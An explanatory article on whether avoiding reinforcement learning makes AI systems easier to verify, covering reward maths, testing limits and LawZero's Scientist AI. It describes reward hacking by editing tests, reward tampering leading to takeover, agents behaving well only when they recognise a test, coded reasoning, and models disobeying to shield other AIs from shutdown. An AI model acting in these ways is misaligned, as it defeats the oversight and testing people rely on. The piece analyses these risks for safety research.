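# Avoiding reinforcement learning to make AI systems verifiable and robust

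## What reinforcement learning, verification and robustness mean

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by scoring the outputs it tries and adjusting it to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Engineers use it to train controllers for robots, vehicles and aircraft, and developers of large language models use it to turn text predictors into assistants and problem-solvers. Some researchers and safety engineers think that a system trained this way is harder to verify than one trained to predict, to imitate or to plan with an explicit model, and that developers should avoid RL where failure could cause serious harm. Others would keep RL but limit what it rewards, or think that the amount of RL is the wrong thing to limit. "Reinforcement learning", "verification" and "robustness" each have more than one meaning, and the arguments on both sides depend on which meaning is used.

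### Learning from answers and learning from scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, illustrates RL with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. At first the policy switches the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes, it learns to heat the room when it is cold, without anyone specifying the right action.

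In a language model, the policy is the network. The state is the prompt and the action is usually the whole reply, so one prompt and one reply make up an episode. Training starts from a network that already predicts text well, rather than from random behaviour as in classical RL.

The main alternative to reinforcement learning is imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce demonstrated behaviour without scoring the results. For language models, this usually means supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects prompts with expert answers and trains the model to make those answers likely. A model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) gives the training loss as the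 negative logarithm of that product, which equals the sum of the tokens' negative log probabilities.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, put the two update rules side by side. For a single example, the supervised update is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^{*} \mid x)$$

and the policy-gradient update, the basic rule of RL for language models, is

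$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x).$$

The adjustable numbers in the network are $\theta$, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change that one training step makes to them. The prompt or situation is $x$, the expert's answer is $y^{*}$, and $y$ is an answer from the system itself. The notation $y \sim \pi_\theta$ means that $y$ is drawn from the system's own probabilities, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to $y$ given $x$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which to move the numbers to make the answer more likely, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward. The sign $\propto$ means that only the step size is left out.

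SFT always makes a given correct output more likely, whereas the policy gradient makes the system's own outputs more or less likely, by an amount that depends on the score. A negative score makes an output less likely, which SFT can do only indirectly, by making other outputs more likely.

Trainers rarely use the raw score, because scores from a handful of samples are noisy, especially when most are 0 or 1. Instead, they subtract a baseline and use the difference, which they call the advantage. In one method that Lambert describes, the baseline is the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. If a model writes eight answers to a maths problem and two are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and each wrong answer has an advantage of 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29.

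In a task with many steps, the probability of a sequence of events is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The derivation of the policy gradient takes the logarithm, which turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient. A trainer can therefore improve a policy by running it in an environment that nobody has described in equations and recording the score. But such training need not produce a description of how the environment behaves that an engineer could use to verify the policy.

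### Where the reward and the data come from

Rewards for language models come from two main sources. In RL from human feedback, people compare answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The other source is an automatic checker. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) contrasts the reward model, a learned judge, with the checker, a program.

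Lambert gives examples of each. An explanation of opportunity cost has no single correct wording, so only a learned judge can score its clarity and helpfulness. When the task is to sum the primes below 20, a short program extracts the final number from the reply and gives a reward of 1 if it equals 77. When the task is to write a Fibonacci function, the checker runs the code and tests that it returns 0, 1 and 55 for inputs 0, 1 and 10.

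A reward model at best approximates what people want, and optimising hard against it tends to produce outputs they don't want. A checker applies its test exactly, but the test may cover less than the designer intended. For example, a function that merely looked up those three Fibonacci values would earn the same reward as a correct one. Getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. The prime-number checker also ignores how the model reached 77. A reward that depends only on the final result is called outcome-based, while a process-based reward scores each step on whether it looks sound.

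RL methods also differ in where their data come from. In online RL, the policy keeps producing new outputs during training and learns from the scores they receive. In offline RL, it learns from a fixed dataset. Direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a language model using stored pairs of better and worse answers, is offline in its standard form. Lambert finds that it performs slightly worse than online RL in several comparisons, though developers still use it widely because it is simple. The difference matters for safety because an offline learner cannot try something outside its dataset and discover that it scores well.

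RL methods also differ in what they learn. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) defines model-free RL as learning a policy, or an estimate of how much reward to expect from each situation, directly from experience. Model-based RL first learns a world model, which predicts how the environment responds to actions, and then uses it to learn the policy. Either approach can run online or offline. Both differ from planning with equations that engineers wrote, which needs no reward training.

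### Staying close to the starting point

Developers who apply RL to a language model usually want to change some of its behaviour and keep the rest. The standard device is a penalty on distance from the model as it stood before RL, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

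where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the policy's own outputs. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those same outputs. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one favours outputs that the old one thought unlikely. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \;=\; \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

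The new probability of an output is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / $\beta$), and $Z(x)$ only rescales the results to sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves this formula. For a fixed prompt, the proof uses a multiplier $\lambda$ to require that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives $r(y) - \beta(\log[\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)] + 1) + \lambda = 0$, and solving for $\pi(y)$ yields the formula. The form is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and through control theory, and finds that language model researchers largely rediscovered it independently.

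How much the reference policy constrains the result depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose the old model gives some answer a probability of one in a million, and that this answer alone earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. Its new probability is about seven in a million with $\beta = 0.5$ and 99.8% with $\beta = 0.05$. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), as $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs among those to which the old model gave nonzero probability. This restriction excludes few outputs in practice, because a language model gives almost every string a nonzero probability.

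What testers learned about the old model therefore still largely applies to the new one if $\beta$ is large, but may not if $\beta$ is small. Practical algorithms only approximate the optimum, and Lambert observes that many reasoning models are trained without the penalty, in which case the formula doesn't limit how far the new model moves from the old one.

### Where reinforcement learning begins and ends

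According to the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, the core of RL is that some outputs are better than others, but nobody knows, even afterwards, what any particular output should ideally have been. The system must therefore try things out and exploit what works. Both model-free and model-based RL are central cases of this. A language model trained only to predict text is not, because the next token in the training text is the right answer. Byrnes considers the difference relevant to safety, because one can guess roughly how a text predictor will continue an ordinary document, but can learn almost nothing from a game-playing RL system's source code about which moves it will make, except that they tend to win.

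He offers this as a loose definition, and the mathematics shows why a strict one is hard to come by. Wu and colleagues rewrite the supervised update as a policy gradient. Let the system produce its own answers, and give it a reward of zero unless the answer matches the expert's exactly. For an exact match, let the reward be $1/\pi_\theta(y^{*}\mid x)$, one divided by the probability that the model currently gives to that answer, and treat this number as a constant during the update. The average policy-gradient update is then

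$$\pi_\theta(y^{*}\mid x)\cdot\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y^{*}\mid x)}\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^{*}\mid x) \;=\; \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^{*}\mid x),$$

which is the supervised update. A model that would write the expert's answer once in a million attempts receives a reward of a million when it does, and the two factors cancel. *GFT* (2026) derives the same equivalence and calls SFT a "degenerate RL setting". Another route to it appears in *Distill Where You Fail* (2026), which treats SFT as RL on answers sampled from a teacher, with every token receiving an advantage of exactly 1.

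The equivalence has had some practical use. Wu and colleagues attribute unstable training and poor generalisation to the $1/\pi_\theta$ factor, and cancel it by multiplying each token's loss by that token's probability. Training still uses only expert demonstrations, but on one small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the change raised the average gain across five benchmarks from 2.09 to 15.66 points.

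The two kinds of training are still not interchangeable. The constructed reward requires the expert's answer in advance, which Byrnes's second condition rules out, and unlike an ordinary scorer's reward, it changes with the model's own probabilities. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) also points out that when one treats each token as a separate action, the text before it still comes from the demonstration, so the model never practises continuing from its own earlier choices.

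The boundary is also unclear in the other direction. A developer can train one model by RL and then fine-tune a second to imitate its answers, a common way of producing smaller reasoning models. The second model is not trained on reward, but it copies behaviour that a search for reward produced. A rule against RL would have to specify whether it covers such a model. Because of such difficulties, some researchers argue that how freely a training process can search matters more than whether it is called RL.

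### Proof, testing and argument

Verification means establishing that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers do this in three ways, which differ in what they can establish.

A proof shows that a system meets a requirement for every input in a defined set. For a network that advises pilots, the requirement might be that for all distances below five kilometres and all closing speeds up to some limit, the network never recommends turning towards the other aircraft. If the requirement also concerns the motion of the aircraft, the proof is only valid where the equations of motion are accurate. The requirement must also be written as mathematics, and nobody has done that for "gives honest advice" over all possible conversations.

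In statistical testing, engineers run the system on a sample of cases and infer its failure rate. If they see no failures in $n$ independent trials, the rule of three bounds the failure rate at about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%, which is close to $3/n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing at this confidence level that the failure rate is below one in a hundred therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. A single failure in those three million trials raises the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

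The arithmetic is the same however a system was trained, but its assumptions may hold for some systems and not others. It assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the same range of situations as actual use, and that the system behaves in the test as it would outside it. Further training produces a different policy, and the count from earlier trials does not automatically apply to it.

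The remaining method is a structured argument from evidence, known as an assurance case or safety case. It divides the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use into smaller claims and supports each with whatever fits, such as a proof about one component, test results for another, and an operating limit or an independent backup for a third. An assurance case can cover systems that are too complicated to prove correct and that encounter danger too rarely to be tested exhaustively. However, people must judge whether the smaller claims together justify the main one, and they can't tell from the argument itself that a hazard was overlooked.

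### Changed conditions and hostile ones

Robustness means keeping acceptable behaviour when inputs are unusual, conditions change or an adversary interferes. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system encounters in training and those it encounters in use. For example, a driving system trained in dry weather may encounter snow, or a language model trained mostly on textbook problems may be given a badly worded one. Nobody has chosen these new situations to make the system fail, so its failure rate among them is meaningful, and a tester who can sample the new conditions can apply the rule of three again.

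An adversary studies the system before choosing an input. For example, someone might put stickers on a road sign so that a camera misreads it, or try thousands of phrasings until a chatbot gives instructions it should withhold. The average failure rate is then a poor measure of the risk, because an adversary who finds a fault that ordinary users would meet once in ten million conversations can trigger it repeatedly. Three million trials on ordinary inputs without a failure don't bound how often an adversary can make the system fail. A proof that covers every input in a set does hold against an adversary, provided the adversary's inputs are in that set.

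RL can create this kind of pressure without a human attacker. A reward model learns from a limited collection of human judgements and makes mistakes outside it. Online training then produces many answers and reinforces those that score highest, including any that the reward model has overrated. A reward model that is accurate on ordinary answers can therefore still fail as a training signal, because training moves the policy away from such answers.

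## The argument that reward-trained agents cannot be tested for safety

The strongest case against RL combines four claims. First, reward reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not the designers intended it. Second, a capable agent can score best by taking control of the source of its reward. Third, an agent that recognises a test has reason to behave well until the test is over. Fourth, once developers reward a language model for its final answers, they lose their main reason to trust the reasoning it writes before answering. Most people who make this case are worried about future systems that plan better than humans, but the first claim also applies to less advanced systems.

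### How reward spreads a successful cheat

Suppose a coding model's reward is the fraction of automatic tests that its program passes. On 1% of attempts it cheats, for instance by editing the tests so that anything passes, and scores 1.0. On the other 99% it works honestly and scores 0.6 on average. For simplicity, let every honest attempt score exactly 0.6. Under the KL-penalised optimum, the new probability of cheating, $p$, satisfies

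$$\frac{p}{1-p} \;=\; \frac{0.01}{0.99}\,\exp(0.4/\beta).$$

With $\beta = 0.2$ the exponential is about 7.4, and cheating rises from 1% to about 7%. With $\beta = 0.05$ it is about 2,981, and cheating rises to about 97%. Cheating increases because it scores better and training optimizes only the score, even though nobody intended to reward cheating.

Cheating may be concentrated on some tasks, which an average would not show. Suppose honest work passes every test on the easy 60% of tasks and none on the hard 40%. Its average pass rate is still 0.6, but cheating now has an advantage only on the hard tasks. With $\beta = 0.2$, cheating rises to about 60% on the hard tasks and stays at 1% on the easy ones. An evaluator who samples mostly easy tasks would see almost no change.

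Supervised fine-tuning on honest demonstrations does not push the model toward cheating, because it never compares the scores of honest work and cheating. If some demonstrations contain cheating, the model will tend to cheat about as often as they do, regardless of how well cheating scores. Selecting demonstrations by score reintroduces the push. For example, if honest programs pass 60% of the tests and cheating programs pass all of them, a filter that keeps only perfect scores will select only cheating programs.

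Reward can also reduce cheating. If the checker catches the cheat and scores it 0, the same formula with $\beta = 0.2$ cuts cheating from 1% to about 0.05%. RL amplifies whatever the checker rewards, rightly or wrongly, so the objection is about cheats that the checker misses. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give a reason to expect some mistakes in any reward: people's beliefs about how to reach their goals distort the rewards they specify, which then mix means with ends. A designer can close the loopholes that someone has found, but how often real language models exploit the others is an empirical question, discussed below.

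### Taking control of the reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that even a perfect measure of what people want would not solve this problem, because the agent must still work out what the reward refers to. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains the argument by imagining a magic box that accurately displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as reward.

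Two hypotheses then fit everything the agent has seen. On one, the reward equals the number on the box. On the other, it equals the number that the camera sees. Both give the same probability to every past reward, so by Bayes' rule the evidence cannot change their relative standing:

$$\frac{P(\text{camera}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{box}\mid\text{data})} \;=\; \frac{P(\text{camera})}{P(\text{box})}.$$

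The agent can distinguish between the hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then follows the number on the paper, which refutes the box hypothesis. From then on the agent maximises the number the camera sees, and the state of the world matters to it only when it affects the camera.

The conclusion that this ends in catastrophe rests on six assumptions:

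1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a human.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and gathers information when the information is worth more than it costs.
3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis that its designers intended.
4. Experiments on the source of the reward are cheap.
5. Its possible actions include some that would let it take over human infrastructure.
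6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game it is possible to win.

Humans would switch off an agent that they caught covering its camera, so tampering increases its reward in the long run only if it can stop them. Even if it could, it could always make its reward slightly more secure, for example by building defences against a comet. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a University of Oxford summary of the research, describes the result as competition for energy that leaves people none for growing food.

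How plausible this is depends heavily on the agent's initial beliefs and how far ahead it plans. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step, tampering would earn 1.0 if the camera hypothesis is true, and an experiment forfeits one step's reward. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis probability $q$ and cares about the next $T$ steps, experimenting increases expected reward when roughly $0.4\,qT > 0.6$. The agent must then care about more than 150 steps if $q$ is 1%, and more than 1.5 billion if $q$ is one in a billion. Including the risk that humans intervene would raise both figures.

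Cohen accepts that the argument does not apply to some agents. For a chess program, "I am rewarded for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on planet Earth that evaluates a simulated game, so the program would not use moves to test which is true. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards would lose too much reward by experimenting. Cohen has also designed an agent that works in a sealed room with a human operator and cares only about reward it receives before the door opens. It could still flatter or mislead the operator for reward, but it would gain nothing from consequences outside the room. Short horizons need careful engineering, since an agent that cares about the next hour might break the clock that measures it.

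Other repairs look less promising. Designers could cover the camera during training and press a button to mark those rewards as false. The agent could then adopt the hypothesis that reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Cohen thinks enough complications of this kind might make the tampering hypothesis too implausible for the agent to consider, and would like researchers to test this. Replacing the reward does not necessarily help either. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent infers a person's goal from that person's actions, but it could conclude that the person acted to have certain data entered into the agent's own machine. Cohen considers this somewhat less likely than the equivalent mistake about reward.

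### Whether a trained system pursues reward

The argument so far assumes that training on reward produces an agent that pursues reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, denies this in his essay "Reward is not the optimization target". In a passage quoted in *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, he describes reward as "chiseling cognition into the agent's network" and predicts that deep RL agents will not come to value the reward signal primarily or for its own sake.

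The policy-gradient formula illustrates his point. The reward multiplies the update to the network, but the network need not receive the reward as an input. A coding model rewarded for passing tests might become disposed to write correct code, or to edit the tests, without representing the reward. The host of Hear This Idea compared this view of training to breeding from the best of ten dogs in a litter. The descendants do the task well without ever learning that anyone was selecting for it.

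The objection is weaker for some algorithms, such as those that plan with a learned world model. Designers program these agents to predict the reward from each plan and carry out the plan with the highest prediction, so the agents do aim at predicted reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to an online forum, reports that the writer gwern disputes Turner's claim for a broad range of RL algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments showing how broad that range is.

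Cohen has two replies. First, he argues that to do well at one unfamiliar video game after another, an agent must treat some observation, such as the on-screen score, as evidence of what it should do, and that it can interfere with that observation whether or not anyone calls it reward. Second, he doubts that a system could become far better than any person at maximising reward without trying to. He would describe a program that only ever seeks to win at chess as convinced that reward comes from winning, and he thinks that conviction requires an enormous built-in bias.

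The video-game reply is convincing for agents that keep learning their task from a score. It applies less to models whose developers remove the reward after training. Cohen expects such models to be of limited use in some settings, but limited usefulness is no reason to think they would seek reward.

Humans pose a difficulty for Cohen's argument, because evolution selected them for leaving descendants, yet few pursue that as a goal. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and acts only on what actually happens, so it has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks and contraception, whereas an RL algorithm with a world model can train a policy on situations that have never occurred. In a later interview with the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, he also granted that many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they liked, and that nobody understands the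 brain well enough to explain why. He said his assumption that an agent stays open to the tampering hypothesis is much less plausible for humans than for reinforcement learners. But without knowing why people would refuse the machine, it is hard to be confident that an artificial network trained on reward would behave differently.

*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts Turner's claims as true and important but proposes narrowing them. It argues that developers optimize for reward even if their systems do not. Developers keep the designs that score well and discard the rest, so selection for reward happens between training runs as well as within them.

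Turner's objection means that the catastrophe argument is no longer close to a deduction and instead depends on which goals training produces, which is an open question. The objection does not affect the cheating example, since a habit of editing tests can spread without the model pursuing any goal. It also does not make verification easier, because if training produces goals other than reward, an engineer who knows the reward function exactly still does not know the system's goals.

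### An agent that recognises the test

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to testing. The paper appeared in *Science*, and its co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It concerns long-term planning agents, which Cohen defines in an interview with the Center for AI Policy as algorithms designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when they expect it to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. RL agents with long horizons are the central example in current research.

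*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, describes why it is hard to test whether an agent would escape human control if it could. Evaluators might give the agent a real opportunity to escape, but then it might succeed. They can instead give it a fake opportunity, in a simulation or on an isolated computer. Cohen expects this to work until some agent recognizes that the opportunity is fake. An agent that knows it will be deployed only if it passes the test has a strong incentive not to attempt escape during it.

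A safety test is less informative if the agent can recognise it. Suppose an agent would misbehave in a fraction $f$ of the situations it takes to be real, recognises a fraction $s$ of tests, and always behaves well in those. Evaluators then see failures at a rate of $f(1-s)$. By the rule of three, three hundred trials without a failure bound this rate at about 1%, so the bound on $f$ is $1\%/(1-s)$. That bound is 1% if the agent recognises no tests, 10% if it recognises nine in ten, and 100%, which is no bound at all, if it recognises ninety-nine in a hundred. Evaluators would also find it hard to measure $s$, because an agent that recognises a test may have reason to hide that it does.

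Cohen argues that a technique for tricking agents could succeed in hundreds of papers over several years and still fail on the first agent that recognises it. He also doubts that weaker AI systems could reliably supervise stronger ones if all of them are reinforcement learners. An agent capable of seizing control of its own reward could also set its supervisors' rewards to the maximum, and they would only have to let it. He thinks imitations of humans would not have this incentive, and that a hierarchy of them would amount to a human organisation.

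In the *Science* paper, Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting. In the interview, Cohen suggested that regulators could list the capabilities an agent would need to escape control, estimate the computing power needed to train one, and exempt systems below that threshold. He would also exempt systems that do almost nothing but imitate humans. He admitted that such a rule would stop some harmless systems, and said that governments should relax it once researchers can verify that an advanced planning agent is safe.

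The argument is right that more testing would not help in one case, but that case requires an agent whose goals extend beyond the test. An agent that cares only about its reward in the current episode gains nothing from being deployed later, so it would not give up a rewarding action now for an opportunity next month. It may still behave differently in tests if training rewarded it for recognising when someone was checking. The evidence below concerns whether current language models recognise tests and behave differently when they do.

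The argument also applies only to behavioural testing. A mathematical proof about an agent, or a reliable method of reading its goals from its internal workings, would not depend on its cooperation. Cohen holds that nobody has such a method for agents capable of thwarting human control, or even a plan for getting one. That could change with further research.

Finally, the paper argues that any long-term planning agent has an incentive to deceive humans and thwart their control, however its developers trained it. A ban on RL would therefore miss planners built by other means and cover many reward-trained systems that don't plan. Bengio has since taken up a non-agentic alternative, LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, a predictor trained without reward.

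### Reward and written reasoning

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a late 2024 essay by Nadav Brandes, argues that training a language model with RL removes the grounds for relying on its written reasoning to reveal its intentions. Reading those intentions before the model acts would otherwise seem to offer supervisors a way around the testing problem. Brandes was responding to reports that OpenAI had used RL to train its reasoning models o1 and o3.

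Brandes regards pure language models as relatively safe, because training teaches them to mimic text written at a human level and puts little pressure on them to exceed it. Each step in a chain of thought comes from a model trained only to produce a plausible next token, so it has no reason to lie strategically or send coded messages to itself. RL applies the score for the final result to the whole reply, so when an answer scores well, the policy-gradient update reinforces every token of the reasoning that led to it. This includes sentences that help the model reach the answer but that a human reader would misunderstand. Brandes concludes that RL rewards planning ahead, and that the model may learn to write text that looks logical but carries extra information only it can use. He doubts that requiring the text to look logical would prevent this.

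Brandes accepts RL from human feedback, which he thinks mostly encourages models to use knowledge they already have. He objects to what he calls open-ended RL, which makes models more capable by rewarding them for solving hard problems. One commenter asked why the argument about planning would apply to open-ended RL but not to RL from human feedback. Both use the same update rule, so the distinction has to depend on what is rewarded. Brandes answers that planning and strategy help much more with complex problems than with writing something a user will like. This is plausible for short replies, but less so when human raters judge long tasks.

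The same commenter, a machine learning researcher, thought that RL could make models easier to supervise. He imagined a large and a small model learning to solve problems such as 6 + 2 modulo 5. The large one learns from question-and-answer pairs to produce the result directly, and nobody can see how it does so. The small one fails at this, but succeeds once RL rewards it for reasoning that ends in the right answer. Since it could not solve the problems without writing, its answers probably depend at least partly on the text. Researchers can check by replacing the reasoning with plausible but wrong steps and seeing whether the answers get worse. They can also paraphrase the text during training to disrupt any code hidden in its wording.

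Another commenter doubted that the computation moves into the text. He saw the text as a projection of hidden reasoning that remains as opaque as ever. That doubt also applies to pure language models. A model that imitates human explanations may also imitate people's after-the-fact justifications for their decisions, even if, as Brandes can argue, its training gives it no incentive to mislead.

The researcher agreed that applying RL to a given model probably makes it riskier, but argued that, at a given level of capability, a weaker text generator with RL is easier to supervise than a stronger one without it. Brandes rejected this comparison because he thinks the priority is to avoid dangerous levels of capability, and he counts the weakness of systems without open-ended RL as an advantage. He also pointed out that a developer can prompt an ordinary language model to reason step by step.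 The researcher did not expect such systems to become good enough at long problems to compete. If the researcher is right, avoiding RL keeps reasoning more trustworthy mainly by accepting less capable systems.

### Small controllers

Most of this argument does not apply to the small controllers that engineers train for heaters, motors or drones. They write no reasoning, have no concept of a test, and form no hypotheses about cameras or programmers. They also usually have short horizons. Many RL methods multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1, and these weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the total is equivalent to 100 steps at full value, or two seconds for a controller that acts 50 times a second.

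Reward can still reinforce the wrong behaviour in such a system. Lambert's thermostat might learn to switch the heater on and off every few seconds, because its reward ignores wear. If the sensor sits beside the heater, the policy can learn to keep the sensor at 70°F while the rest of the room stays cold. Like the agent with the magic box, it would then produce the right measurement without the outcome the measurement was meant to track, but it would have learned to do so by trial and error, with no plan to deceive anyone. An engineer can find this fault by putting a second thermometer across the room, since the thermostat cannot detect the test.

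## LawZero's Scientist AI, a predictor trained without reward

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, is trying to build the Scientist AI, a system that estimates what is true and has no preference about what happens as a result. Its scientific director, Yoshua Bengio, co-wrote the *Science* paper on long-term planning agents, and the Scientist AI is his alternative to such agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and argues that training is very unlikely to make it dangerous.

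In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation with a podcast, Bengio recalled showing a group of RL researchers a slide that read only "Reinforcement learning is evil". He also worries about the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate human text, because imitating people may include imitating their wish to survive. He mentioned experiments in which models disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from shutdown, which he finds hard to explain as a way of getting reward. He would therefore not be satisfied with an ordinary text predictor, which Brandes regards as relatively safe.

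### Turning text into evidence

The design begins by rewriting the training text. An ordinary language model learns to continue documents, so it may learn to repeat a falsehood that enough documents assert. A Scientist AI would instead learn from two kinds of records. A factual record states something that someone has measured, proved or obtained by running a program. A communication act records that a source said something, and where and when. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes the true statement that the Flat Earth Society's website made this claim in 2025. Most text becomes a communication act by default. Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm.

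The system then has to explain why the source made the claim. The candidate explanations must always include that the claim is true. Whether it is true is a latent variable, meaning the data do not directly reveal it. Other latent variables might describe the speaker's motives or the group the speaker belongs to.

An invented example shows how this differs from imitation. Suppose a claim about a drug is initially as likely to be true as false, and that a typical source would make it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. After one source makes the claim, the odds that it is true are 4 to 1. Ten independent sources would raise the odds to about a million to 1, but if nine of the ten copied the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1. A system that only imitates text has ten examples to imitate in both cases, while one that considers whether the sources copied each other can tell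 the cases apart.

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that current language models mostly reject conspiracy theories despite being trained on many of them. Bengio agreed, but said that the models still learn biases that most people share.

The factual records mainly teach the system how to express a fact as opposed to a report of what someone said. Users can then ask questions in the factual form and get the system's own estimate. Most easily verified facts concern mathematics and computer programs, but many of the most important questions concern people and politics. Bengio expects the factual form to carry over to these subjects, and thinks that where it doesn't, the system will give probabilities far from 0 and 1. The system could fail in a worse way, by learning that in politics the factual form means "what respectable sources say" and answering confidently in that sense.

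Bengio and colleagues think this is unlikely because one underlying fact can explain measurements, paraphrases and contradictory claims from many sources, while a mistaken reading would explain fewer of them. They treat this as an assumption to test experimentally, for example by asking about the same claim in both forms and checking whether the answers differ where they should.

### Training towards the Bayesian posterior

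The training target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that an ideal reasoner would give to a statement after taking all the data into account. For a statement $y$ in a context $x$, it is

$$P_n(y\mid x) \;=\; P_0(y\mid x, D_n),$$

where $D_n$ is the fixed set of $n$ training records and $P_0$ is the prior, the reasoner's beliefs before seeing them. The prior covers a very broad range of causal explanations and favours shorter ones.

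Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly, so a neural network $Q$, the Predictor, learns to approximate it. Training minimises an objective that equals zero only when $Q$ matches $P_n$ on every query. Bengio and colleagues require this property but do not choose a particular objective.

Part of the training signal comes from inconsistencies between the network's own answers. For any latent statement $z$, the laws of probability require that

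$$Q(y\mid x) = Q(z\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x,z) + Q(\lnot z\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x,\lnot z).$$

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.7 that a bridge was overloaded, 0.9 that it would collapse if overloaded, and 0.1 that it would collapse otherwise. The right-hand side is then 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66. If the network gives 0.3 when asked directly about a collapse, at least one of its answers must change. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether current frontier models are already consistent in this way without special training, and notes earlier findings that language models violate even simpler rules of probability. Answers can be consistent but false, so the data have to rule out the false ones.

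A second network, the Explainer, proposes latent statements worth considering. For a mathematical conjecture, it might propose the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates the probability of each step, and the system can average over several sets of proposals instead of answering directly. In its non-technical overview, LawZero accepts that the Explainer may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because the Predictor evaluates them. The Predictor must therefore evaluate arguments accurately even if the Explainer has learned to generate misleading ones.

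Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest when its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the form of the model, and not on what effects the answers would have. An honest answer can be wrong. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, even the exact posterior will underestimate it.

### The guardrail

Ordinary code, called the scaffold, stands between the Predictor and its users. Before releasing an answer $q$, the scaffold asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm $H$ is if it releases the answer and how likely if it withholds it. It withholds the answer when

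$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H\mid c,\text{release } q) \;-\; \operatorname{logit} Q(H\mid c,\text{withhold}) \;\ge\; \alpha.$$

Here $c$ is the context, $\operatorname{logit} p$ is the logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$, and $\alpha$ is a threshold that people choose. If releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the difference is about 2.3. A threshold of 0.1 would block that answer but allow any that raises the odds of harm by less than about 10%.

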